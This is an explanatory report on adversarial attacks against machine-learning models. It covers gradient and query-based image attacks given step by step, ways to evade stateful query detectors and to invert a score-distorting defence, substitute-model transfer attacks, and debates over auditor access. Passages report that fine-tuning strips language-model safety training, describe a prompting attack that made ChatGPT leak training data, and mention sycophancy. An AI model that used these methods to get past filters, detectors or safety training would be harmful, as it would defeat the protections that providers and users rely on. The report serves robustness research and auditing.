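The tester picks a random starting point within ε of the original input, computes the gradient there and takes a small step of size α. The projection Π then moves any number outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. The tester repeats the gradient step and projection a fixed number of times, and may run the search again from other random points.

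On the two-feature model, PGD does no better than FGSM. Starting from the original input with α = 0.1, it moves through (0.3, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.9) to (0.1, 1.0), which the projection pulls back to (0.15, 0.95), the same point FGSM reaches. On the one-input network, a run that starts above 0.5 follows a downward slope to x = 1. A random start has a 25% chance of being above 0.5, so the probability that at least one of twenty starts succeeds is 99.7%.

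Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra effort matters. As a defence, they trained two networks on PGD examples (adversarial training), then attacked the resulting model files. The limit was 0.3 for the digit network and 8 colour levels out of 256 for the photograph network.

| Attack on the file | Accuracy on digits (MNIST) | Accuracy on photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
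| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

Within each column, the model file is the same and only the tester's effort changes. The share of inputs that an attack breaks is a lower bound on a deep network's vulnerability, because a better search might break more. The last row took 2,000 gradients per image, which a tester with the file can compute without sending any queries.

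A tester's attack can also stop improving before it finds the worst input. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around several images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a reason for caution, because it found more bends in networks along the line from an image to its FGSM version than in random directions. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks being nearly linear. FGSM relies on this assumption and often works even though the assumption does not hold.

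A model trained against a weak attack can do well when tested with that attack and still be vulnerable to stronger ones. In the 2014 experiments, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no resistance to PGD. The 17.9% is evidence only about an attacker who takes a single step.

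### What the result covers

A test of this kind measures how well a model resists an attacker who has its file. It is appropriate when the weights are published, or when a company wants to know what a thief could do with the file. It does not cover the serving pipeline, query limits or detection of suspicious traffic.

An attack that succeeds on the model file can fail against the deployed service because of the pipeline alone. If the service rounds each feature to the nearest whole number before running the model, the original input (0.4, 0.7) and the adversarial input (0.15, 0.95) both become (0, 1), so both get the same reply.

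Results on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how much the file helps an attacker. Accuracy fell to 45.8% when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the file, but only to 64.2% when they prepared the inputs on a separately trained copy of the network. Even in the second case, the attacker knew the architecture and had the training data, as few customers of a commercial service do. Whether such inputs also transfer to a live service is a separate question.

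### Gradient masking

A test on the file can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer adds the rounding step to the two-feature model as a defence, and a tester attacks the two together at (0.6, 0.7) with ε = 0.25. The input rounds to (1, 1), which the model puts in class 1. A slight change to either feature doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD starting from this point therefore don't move, and the tester records the model as robust. Yet 27% of random points within the limit round to (0, 1), which the model puts in class 0, so ten random guesses have about a 96% chance of finding one.

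Researchers call this gradient masking: the model resists attack only because its gradients are uninformative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, which came about in three ways:

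- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence changes the input or the network at random, so a single sample misleads the attacker.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the input through a long chain of computations, which shrinks or inflates the gradient until it is useless.

Each of these problems has a remedy. For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces the step that breaks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, they compute the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. The gradient then has the usual signs, and one step leads to (0.35, 0.95), which rounds to (0, 1) and flips the class. Against a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Against a long chain, they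 change variables so that the gradient doesn't pass through the chain.

With these methods Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of them, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the partially broken one. The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy. The data sets and limits differed, so these figures are not a ranking of the defences.

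Attacks without gradients are a useful check because gradient masking does not affect them. An attacker with the file can do everything a customer can, so a gradient attack that does worse than a query-only attack, or than random guessing, has probably gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, a larger ε does not make attacks more successful, or some attacks fail even with no limit on ε, when the attacker can replace the whole image. They caution that these signs may not catch every case. A failed gradient-free attack is also weak evidence of safety, because such attacks search large inputs slowly.

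Masking also matters for an endpoint, because a remote attacker who estimates slopes from large steps, or who looks only for a change of label, never uses the gradient that the defence hides. A developer who relied on a flawed test of the file could put a model online that customers can fool.

### What deeper access finds

A tester with the model file can use more than its gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) surveys what outside auditors can do with different kinds of access and discusses what black-box audits miss. At the time, all publicly known outside audits of the most advanced models had been black-box.

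When a harmful request fails, an auditor who can only send queries cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. A model that depends on its filter is dangerous once someone has the file, because they can run it without the filter. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can also bring out abilities the developer suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety training.

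An auditor who can only query a model may find a failure but can't establish that none exists, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The auditor can compare a limited number of replies to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. An auditor with access to the model's internal values can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier can't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading internal values are still imperfect.

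The usual labels for access leave out "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results. An auditor can use these to trace a fault to its cause and avoid repeating tests the developer has already run.

The survey supports a claim about which methods are available, but it does not measure how many flaws each level of access uncovers in the same system. It also acknowledges that black-box attacks on language models can compete with white-box ones, and that some of the most effective use prompts that people write by hand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as a minimum because they carry fewer risks and show how the system would behave in practice.

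OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) have since described a middle course, used in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It let the testers read the reasoning written by the models that monitor conversations for danger, and it switched off selected protections and its account-banning system for them. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its safeguards, models with protection ranging from none to full, design documents, lists of known weaknesses, and the scores its filters assign.

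Neither account lists the model's weights among the materials provided. The testers had grey-box access, though far more than any customer gets. Both companies report that the testers found weaknesses in the safeguards and that the findings led to improvements.

Anthropic says the deeper access let testers aim at promising targets instead of searching blindly. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against one layer of defence at a time. OpenAI points out that real attackers would have none of these advantages and would find some of the same failures much harder to reach. The tests therefore show that a weakness exists, but not how long an ordinary account could look for it before being blocked. Most of the evidence also comes from the two companies. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST, which houses CAISI, confirmed the work and referred readers to the companies'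 posts.

### Training data in open and closed models

Research on memorised text shows both how misleading a customer-level test can be and how much a customer can find. Language models can repeat passages of their training data word for word, including private information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two measures of this memorisation. A passage is discoverable if the model completes it when given its opening words, a test that requires the training data. It is extractable if an attacker without the training data can find a prompt that produces it.

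Earlier studies had estimated that many models would reproduce roughly 1% of their training data when tested by someone who had that data. The best-known real attack, on the language model GPT-2 in 2021, had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001%. Either attackers without the data could extract very little, or they were extracting much more and could not tell which outputs came from the training data.

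Nasr and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine models whose files and training data were both public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens of output and searched the training data for exact matches at least 50 tokens long. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised, and each model yielded between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences. The earlier team, which didn't have GPT-2's training data, had confirmed about 600 by searching the web by hand, a count that far understated how well the attack worked.

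The same kind of test on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, found almost nothing. The model appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model. Nasr and colleagues suspected that its training as a chat assistant was hiding the memorised text. They found a way of prompting that made it abandon its chat style and release training data 150 times as often. OpenAI kept the training data secret, so the researchers checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text. They confirmed more than 10,000 memorised examples using $200 worth of queries.

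The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing. To their knowledge, the attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. Other people had noticed the odd behaviour in early August but did not realise that the text came from the training data.

The attack needed only a customer's access. The first test with that access had given the model a clean result, but larger open models had leaked more than smaller ones, which gave reason to doubt it. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024), Yash More argued that testing a single model with a single style of prompt understates the danger. An attacker who combined different prompts, model sizes and checkpoints saved during training extracted up to twice as much, even after the developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Attackers can easily get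 these models and checkpoints when a developer publishes a whole model family.

### The dispute over access

Providers object that every additional person with deep access is another way for a model or a trade secret to leak. The trade association CCIA Europe commented on draft EU rules for general-purpose AI models in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted regulators to rely on documents first, then on an endpoint, and to seek weights or source code only as a last resort. It also wanted binding security requirements for outside experts, and warned that an expert who evaluates several competitors could leak secrets between them. In the United States, OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because the work takes expertise,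 resources and access that no state can fully match.

Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a risk but argue that auditors don't need to take the model file away. In what they call de facto white-box access, a provider can run an auditor's programs on its own servers and return only the results. Auditors can also write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Those who need unrestricted access can work at the provider's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules already bind financial auditors who see confidential records. Casper and colleagues add that the provider's employees may be the greater risk, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

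A provider cannot safely return everything an auditor's program computes, because some internal values would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues describe designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough as an open problem, and suggest that someone should settle the dispute when a provider objects to a request.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through application programming interfaces (APIs, the endpoints that programs use) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". CCIA Europe stresses that the Act permits an evaluation only to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when information from the provider has proved insufficient.

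The Commission adopted the detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July 2026. They have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A request for access may cover the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access that the provider's employees have, and go beyond it. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede it.

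The Commission can also make a provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. CCIA Europe had asked for this power to be removed, arguing that logs are essential for security and that controlled testing environments could keep the evaluation confidential. Both positions are reasonable, because a provider could prepare for tests it can watch but may not notice a theft without logs.

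The industry got part of what it wanted on experts. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft gave providers no formal way to object to an expert's appointment. The final text lets providers submit reasoned observations about an expert's suitability. The Commission must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

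## Laboratory tests that imitate a remote service

To study attackers who have only an ordinary customer's access, researchers often take a local model and use only its outputs. A local model runs quickly, has no per-query fee and has no other users to disturb. The researchers place it inside a short program, called a wrapper, that accepts an input, runs the model and returns only the scores or the winning label. The wrapper counts the queries and stops the attack at a limit, often 10,000 per image.

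A wrapper usually imitates only the service's reply, not the rest of the serving pipeline. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) notes that earlier black-box studies typically left out the preprocessing, so the attacker's array went directly into the network.

### Square Attack: searching with scores

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, described a score-based attack that never estimates a gradient. It works by trial and error:

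1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colour values by the full ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change inside the square to +ε or −ε, again at random.
3. Query the model and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
4. Keep the square if the margin has fallen, and discard it otherwise.
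5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the margin is negative, which means that the model has picked a wrong class.

On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of the area. They are 18 pixels wide after 200 attempts and 3 pixels wide after 8,000.

The two-feature model shows why this can work without gradients. The attacker again has the input (0.4, 0.7) and ε = 0.25, but changes one feature at a time instead of a square. A random start at (0.65, 0.45) gives the correct class a probability of 0.794. Moving x₂ to 0.95 lowers this to 0.701, so the attacker keeps the change. Moving x₁ to 0.15 then lowers it to 0.463, which flips the predicted class. After three queries, the attacker has reached the same point as FGSM.

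Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on three widely used convolutional networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ε = 0.05. It needed an average of 197 queries against Inception v3, 73 against ResNet-50 and 31 against VGG-16. The earlier method with the lowest averages had needed 471, 129 and 95. Square Attack failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception v3 and on none for the other two. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.

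When the researchers scattered the same number of altered pixels across the image, each with its own random sign, instead of grouping them in a square, the average for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. A compact square has more effect on the network's first layer because it covers whole filters at once.

These averages include only successful attacks, which can make a weak method look better than it is. In a second test, which limited the total size of the change, an older attack called SimBA needed an average of 651 queries against Inception v3, while Square Attack needed 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images that every attack in the comparison could fool, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

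Square Attack is also useful to a tester who has the model file. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD kept 89.3% accuracy in their strongest test. Square Attack lowered this to 88.25%, close to the best published result of 88.13%. It used up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of 20,000, which few customers could send. When the limit applied to the total size of the change, PGD with 100 random starts left such digit networks with 59.8% accuracy because gradient masking made it less effective, while Square Attack left them with 16.7%.

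### HopSkipJump: searching with labels

An attacker who sees only labels has no margin to reduce. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start instead from an image that the model already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original:

1. Blend the original with random noise until the model misclassifies it.
2. Search by halving along the line back to the original, and stop just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.
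3. Send about 100 copies with small random nudges. Average the nudges, counting those that keep the wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly away from the correct class.
4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is still wrong, and return to step 2.

The attacker uses more nudged copies in each round, so the estimated direction becomes less noisy. To get a particular wrong class as the output, the attacker starts from a picture of that class instead of from noise.

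The distance shrinks as the number of queries grows. For a ResNet-50 model, the table gives the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a median over 100 ImageNet photographs. Boundary Attack is an earlier label-only method that tries random steps and keeps those that leave the label wrong.

| Queries | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, one chosen class | Boundary Attack, any wrong class |
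|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.329 | 0.262 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.219 | 0.234 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.091 | 0.030 |

After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump had brought fewer than half the images within the limit of 0.05. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries to meet the same limit on the same architecture. The photographs differed, so the comparison is rough, but hiding the scores seems to have increased the number of queries the attacker needed by a factor of about a hundred.

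A customer may be unable to achieve the smallest distances in such tests. A change of 0.007 is less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The version of HopSkipJump that minimises the total size of the change reached a median of 0.84 after 20,000 queries, which is about half a level per number when spread evenly over 150,528 numbers. A file that stores only whole levels would lose many of these changes.

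### A comparison from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares Square Attack with RIBA, a new score-based method. In RIBA, the attacker trains a tiny local network to predict how well a given change will work. A second component proposes changes that the network predicts will work well, and both learn from every reply. The attacker updates them 160 times in total between queries, which replaces some queries with local computing.

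The targets were Inception v3 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Each test used 1,000 photographs, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Inception v3: success | Average queries | Median queries | ViT-B/16: success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
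| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack did about as well on Inception v3 as it had in 2019, and on average it needed fewer queries than the newer method, RIBA. Its median query count was three times as high on the transformer, probably because its designers had chosen its initial stripe pattern to suit convolutional networks. RIBA did better on difficult images, averaging 2,069 queries for the hardest 5% on Inception v3, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack.

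### The same attacks through a server

All these counts come from wrappers without a serving pipeline. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, argue that such tests make black-box attacks look too effective. They cite six earlier papers, including the one on Square Attack, and identify three errors in this line of research:

- Some testers resized the photograph first and then altered the small version. This assumes that the attacker knows the model's input size, and it leaves far fewer numbers to search.
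- Testers often skipped image encoding. Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, another commercial service, accept JPEG files. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and part of the attacker's change may disappear with it.
- Some attacks sent impossible pixels. The Bandits attack, which estimates gradients and reuses each estimate to improve the next, doesn't clip its trial images. They can contain colour values below 0 or above 255, which a service would not accept.

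Square Attack clips every trial image to the valid range, so the third error doesn't apply to it.

Wu and colleagues ran SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits against local models and against models on a web server. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, with ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack succeeded less often through the server and needed more queries. Bandits' success rate fell much more. SimBA fooled the models on only about 5% of the images in both settings.

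The SimBA result is weak evidence about the effect of a server, because an attack that nearly always fails can hardly do worse. SimBA's success rate also looks low even for a local model. The 2026 figures imply that it fooled Inception v3 on about 42% of the images within roughly 1,000 queries at the same ε, so Wu and colleagues may have used a weaker version or weaker settings. Their comparison also introduced encoding and resizing together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the other two results.

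The "cloud API" in these attacks was DeepAPI, a service that Wu and colleagues wrote and ran on rented Microsoft Azure machines. They sent queries to Google Cloud Vision and Imagga to time the replies. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, a 2025 version of the paper, concludes in its abstract that attacks are less effective against cloud APIs than research papers suggest. The experiment supports this for one home-made service with a known pipeline, but a commercial provider may resize, encode or filter images differently.

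### Pixels that the model never reads

Resizing can make most of an attacker's queries useless. Suppose a customer uploads a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the server reduces it to 224 by 224. Plain bilinear resizing, without smoothing, computes each new pixel from the four old pixels around one point. The server therefore reads at most

224 × 224 × 4 = 200,704

of the million pixels, or about 20%. The remaining 80% cannot affect the reply. An attacker who measures the slope pixel by pixel gets exactly zero for at least four pixels out of five. Wu and colleagues give these zero gradients as the reason for Bandits' poor results.

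An attacker who estimates the gradient from random directions gets noise instead of zeros for the unread pixels, and has to search 3 million values instead of 150,528. If ε limits each pixel separately, changes to unread pixels only waste queries. If ε limits the total size of the change, they also use up most of the allowed change.

Unread pixels should hinder Square Attack less. After 200 attempts on this upload, its squares would still be 79 pixels wide, and each would cover more than a thousand pixels that the server reads. Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success to the larger search space.

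The 20% figure depends on the resizing method. The PyTorch handler described earlier smooths the image as it shrinks it, so every original pixel within the crop affects the scores. In this example, though, each would have only about a twentieth of the influence of a pixel in the small image. The slopes the attacker tries to measure would be very small, and rounding in the scores could hide them.

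### Attackers who allow for the pipeline

An attacker who knows how the server resizes images can avoid most of these losses. In the example without smoothing, the attacker can look for a change to the 224 by 224 version, then apply each pixel's change to all four original pixels that are averaged to produce it. A weighted average of four equal changes is the same change, so the resized image comes out as planned and no pixel in the upload changes by more than ε.

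Chawin Sitawarin, Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini took this approach further in 2023. In their label-only attacks, the attacker first works out the preprocessing from the service's replies and then searches only for changes that survive it. Such an attacker can reasonably search over the resized image. Doing so is still an error in a test meant to represent someone who knows nothing about the pipeline, because the queries used to learn the preprocessing must also be counted.

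Preparing for several possible preprocessing pipelines can help when the attacker cannot identify the right one. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) tested this with images crafted on a local face-recognition system. Such systems first crop the picture with a face detector, which varies from system to system. Adding varied transformations while crafting the images made them transfer better across detectors, with practically the same amount of visible noise. The method did slightly worse when the local detector matched the target's, but not by enough to reduce the success rate.

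Compression is a different kind of obstacle because it destroys information. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) found that JPEG filtering and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, made most black-box attacks ineffective even at mild settings, though SimBA was an exception. Many of these attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can restore the original label.

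JPEG compression is a serious problem for an attacker who prepares an image on a model without the compression step and uploads it later. If the attacker instead sends every trial image as a JPEG, each reply already reflects the compression, and the search ends only when the compressed image fools the model. This approach requires more queries.

### Time and money

Wu and colleagues report that a local model on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries per second, while a typical server takes between half a second and two seconds for one. If a provider charges $1 per 1,000 requests, a round figure chosen for illustration, the published query counts translate as follows:

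| Task | Queries | Local time | Time through a server, one query at a time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack on ResNet-50, average image | 73 | 0.7 seconds | 37 seconds to 2.4 minutes | 7 cents |
| The limit in Wu and colleagues' test, one image | 1,000 | 10 seconds | 8 to 33 minutes | $1 |
| HopSkipJump, one image, small change | 20,000 | 3.3 minutes | 2.8 to 11 hours | $20 |
| 1,000 images at 1,000 queries each | 1 million | 2.8 hours | 6 to 23 days | $1,000 |

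Researchers prefer local models because attacks through a remote API are slow, as the last row shows. In one part of their study, Wu and colleagues needed 120 hours to run three attacks on three models through DeepAPI with only 100 images. They estimated that 1,000 images could take more than 50 days.

An attacker can save time by sending queries in parallel, because a large service spreads requests over many machines. Twenty simultaneous queries to Google Cloud Vision took 1.1 seconds in total, and a single query took 0.45 seconds. Twenty simultaneous queries to Imagga took 22 seconds, so sending them in parallel helped little there. On DeepAPI, attacking several images at once made the attack about five times as fast overall, with little effect on success rates.

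Speeding up the attack on a single image is harder, because each query in Square Attack depends on the reply to the previous one. Wu and colleagues redesigned the attacks to test a batch of changes at once. HopSkipJump already sends most of its queries in batches, and RIBA can do the same. With batches of 64, RIBA fooled a classifier of small images in 13 rounds on average. This took over 800 queries, compared with 107 when it sent them one at a time.

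Services also limit the rate of requests. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, enough for 20,000 queries in about 11 minutes. Cost and delay therefore burden researchers, who need results on hundreds of images, more than a criminal who wants to get one picture past a filter. The criminal's bigger concern is the number of queries, because each one gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

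### Settings that researchers have neglected

The attacks in these tests cover only part of what a customer might face. Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their survey into 24 combinations of access, feedback and starting data. Half of these combinations had no attacks. For example, no attack combined top-k scores with any useful starting data.

For an untargeted Square Attack, a top-k list works as well as a full list if it has at least two classes. Until the attack succeeds, the correct class has the highest score and its closest rival the second highest, so the attacker can compute the margin between them. A targeted attack is harder because the target class may start far below the listed ones, where the attacker can't see whether its score is rising.

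Suya and colleagues adapted existing techniques to top-k replies and got better results than any earlier method for that setting, but their attack still did worse than attacks that use only labels. An attacker who receives top-k scores can always ignore them and use the label, so the weaker result is due to a shortage of good methods and is no reason for providers to regard top-k scores as safer than labels.

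In their survey, Suya and colleagues also question how researchers compare attacks. Some papers gave a new attack more information than the older attacks they compared it with. In one case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack access to local substitute models too, and the paper's claim that its new attack was better no longer held. They also criticise comparisons of transfer attacks that allow each method the same number of local steps. A real attacker cares about time, and a method with faster steps can run more of them in the same time and succeed more often.

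### Detecting an attack from its queries

Query-based attacks produce a recognisable pattern because their trial images are so similar. After 200 attempts, Square Attack changes less than 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel image between trials. HopSkipJump sends a hundred or more nearly identical images in a row. Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump's designers, expected that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud.

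Stateful detection relies on this similarity. The provider keeps a record of earlier requests and looks for new ones that closely resemble them. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, computes a short fingerprint of each upload so the provider can compare images without storing them whole. It flags an upload whose fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one. The provider can then block the account or refuse to answer.

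Researchers first tested such detectors against standard attacks, which do not disguise their queries. Later attackers weakened the detectors by making successive queries less alike, taking larger steps or transforming each image. They used the detectors' refusals to learn how much variation they needed.

Avoiding detection makes an attack less efficient, since larger steps give a coarser picture of the boundary and every refused query is wasted. A provider cannot make its detector too sensitive, because honest customers also send similar pictures, such as frames from a video. A laboratory test on unrelated ImageNet photographs does not measure how often a detector would wrongly flag such customers.

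### Giving the attacker misleading scores

A provider can also answer every query but alter the scores. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) examined defences that change the displayed margin but not the winning label. An earlier defence of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the scale within each, so the displayed margin gets worse when the attacker improves an image.

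AAA works only until the attacker notices the reversal. On the RegNet-Y network, accuracy was 79.9% under the standard Square Attack but fell to 17.5% when the attacker switched direction after a run of failures, sometimes keeping changes that seemed to make the attack worse. The same method lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% against a second version of AAA, which mixes rising and falling stretches.

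The Dashed Line Defense switches back and forth between two formulas within each interval. It works on the network's raw scores, whose margins can be much larger than 1. With the settings that Fu and colleagues tested, a true margin m between 0 and 6 appears as one of these values:

upper formula: 1.8 + 0.7m

lower formula: 1.8 − 0.3m

The formula depends on where m falls in a series of narrow bands. Suppose the attacker has an image with a true margin of 4, which falls in a lower band and appears as 0.6. A better image with a margin of 3 falls in an upper band and appears as 3.9, and one with a margin of 2 appears as 3.2. The attacker discards both because they look worse than the first image.

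Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 photographs that the undefended networks classified correctly, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. They used four versions of Square Attack: the standard one, one that reverses direction, and two that sometimes accept an apparently worse image to avoid getting stuck. The table shows the accuracy of each combination of defence and network under the version that lowered it most.

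| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| AAA, reversed scale | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AAA, mixed scale | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Random noise added to the input | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

The noise defence also made the networks misclassify between 2.5% and 4.3% of the images when nobody was attacking. The Dashed Line Defense never changes a label, but it distorts the confidence that honest customers see. If only two classes matter, a true margin of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%, but customers see a margin of 0.6, which corresponds to 65%.

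The formulas also have a weakness that none of the four attacks exploited. In this interval, the upper formula never gives a value below 1.8, and the lower formula never gives one above 1.8. An attacker who knows the settings can tell which formula produced a reply and undo it. For example, a displayed value of 0.6 must come from the lower formula, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 4. The defence depends on keeping its settings secret, and the results in the table apply only to attackers who neither know nor infer the settings.

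Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on label-only attacks, because it doesn't move the decision boundary. A customer can ignore the altered scores and use a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump. With 5,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump found adversarial changes of 0.017 or less for half the ResNet-50 images. At $1 per 1,000 requests, that would cost $5 per image.

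## Attempts to fool live commercial services

An attacker can prepare an input to fool a live service in two ways. In a transfer attack, they craft the input on a local model and send it to the service once, hoping it fools the remote model too. In a query attack, such as Square Attack or HopSkipJump, they test inputs on the service itself and use each reply to choose the next one. A transfer attack gives the provider only one upload to notice, but the attacker gets no feedback from the service until they submit the finished input.

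### Where the local model comes from

An attacker does best with an exact copy of the target model, obtained from published weights or a stolen file. They can then compute the target's own gradients, and an input crafted with them can fail only if another part of the serving pipeline interferes. Microsoft's security testers used this approach in an exercise against one of the company's own services.

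An attacker who doesn't have the model file can develop the attack on an open model that does a similar job, which may even be the one the company started from. Such attacks are less reliable. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, even attacks developed on a separately trained copy of the target network were much weaker than those developed on the file itself.

An attacker can also train a substitute model on the service's replies. To fool the service, the substitute only needs gradients that point roughly the right way, whereas a customer who wants to stop paying needs a copy that gives the same answers. Suppose the substitute for the two-feature model has weights (1.2, −0.5) instead of (2, −1). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so with ε = 0.25 it still moves the input from (0.4, 0.7) to (0.15, 0.95), where the true model switches to class 0.

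When a model has many inputs, an attack can work even if the substitute gets some of the weights' signs wrong. For example, if the target is a linear model with 784 weights of equal size, one for each pixel of a small image, a substitute with 60% of the signs right moves the target's weighted sum 20% as far as the true signs would. Random signs typically move it about 4% as far.

### Training a substitute on the replies

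Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried substitute training on three commercial platforms. The first was MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted classifiers for its customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and MetaMind's software spent 36 hours training a network that reached 94.97% accuracy. They never saw its architecture or parameters, and the service returned only a label. The attack had six steps:

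1. Seed inputs. Collect a few examples of what the service expects. The researchers used 150 digits that MetaMind had not trained on. For a second run, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
2. Labels. Send each input to the service and record the label.
3. Training. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images, and train it on the labelled inputs.
4. Synthetic inputs. Use the substitute's gradient to make a new input from each existing one.
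5. Repetition. Get labels for the new inputs, retrain the substitute, and continue for several rounds.
6. Transfer. Craft adversarial examples on the finished substitute with FGSM and send them to the service.

In step 4, the attacker computes how the substitute's output for the service's label, F_y, changes with each pixel, and takes a small step:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

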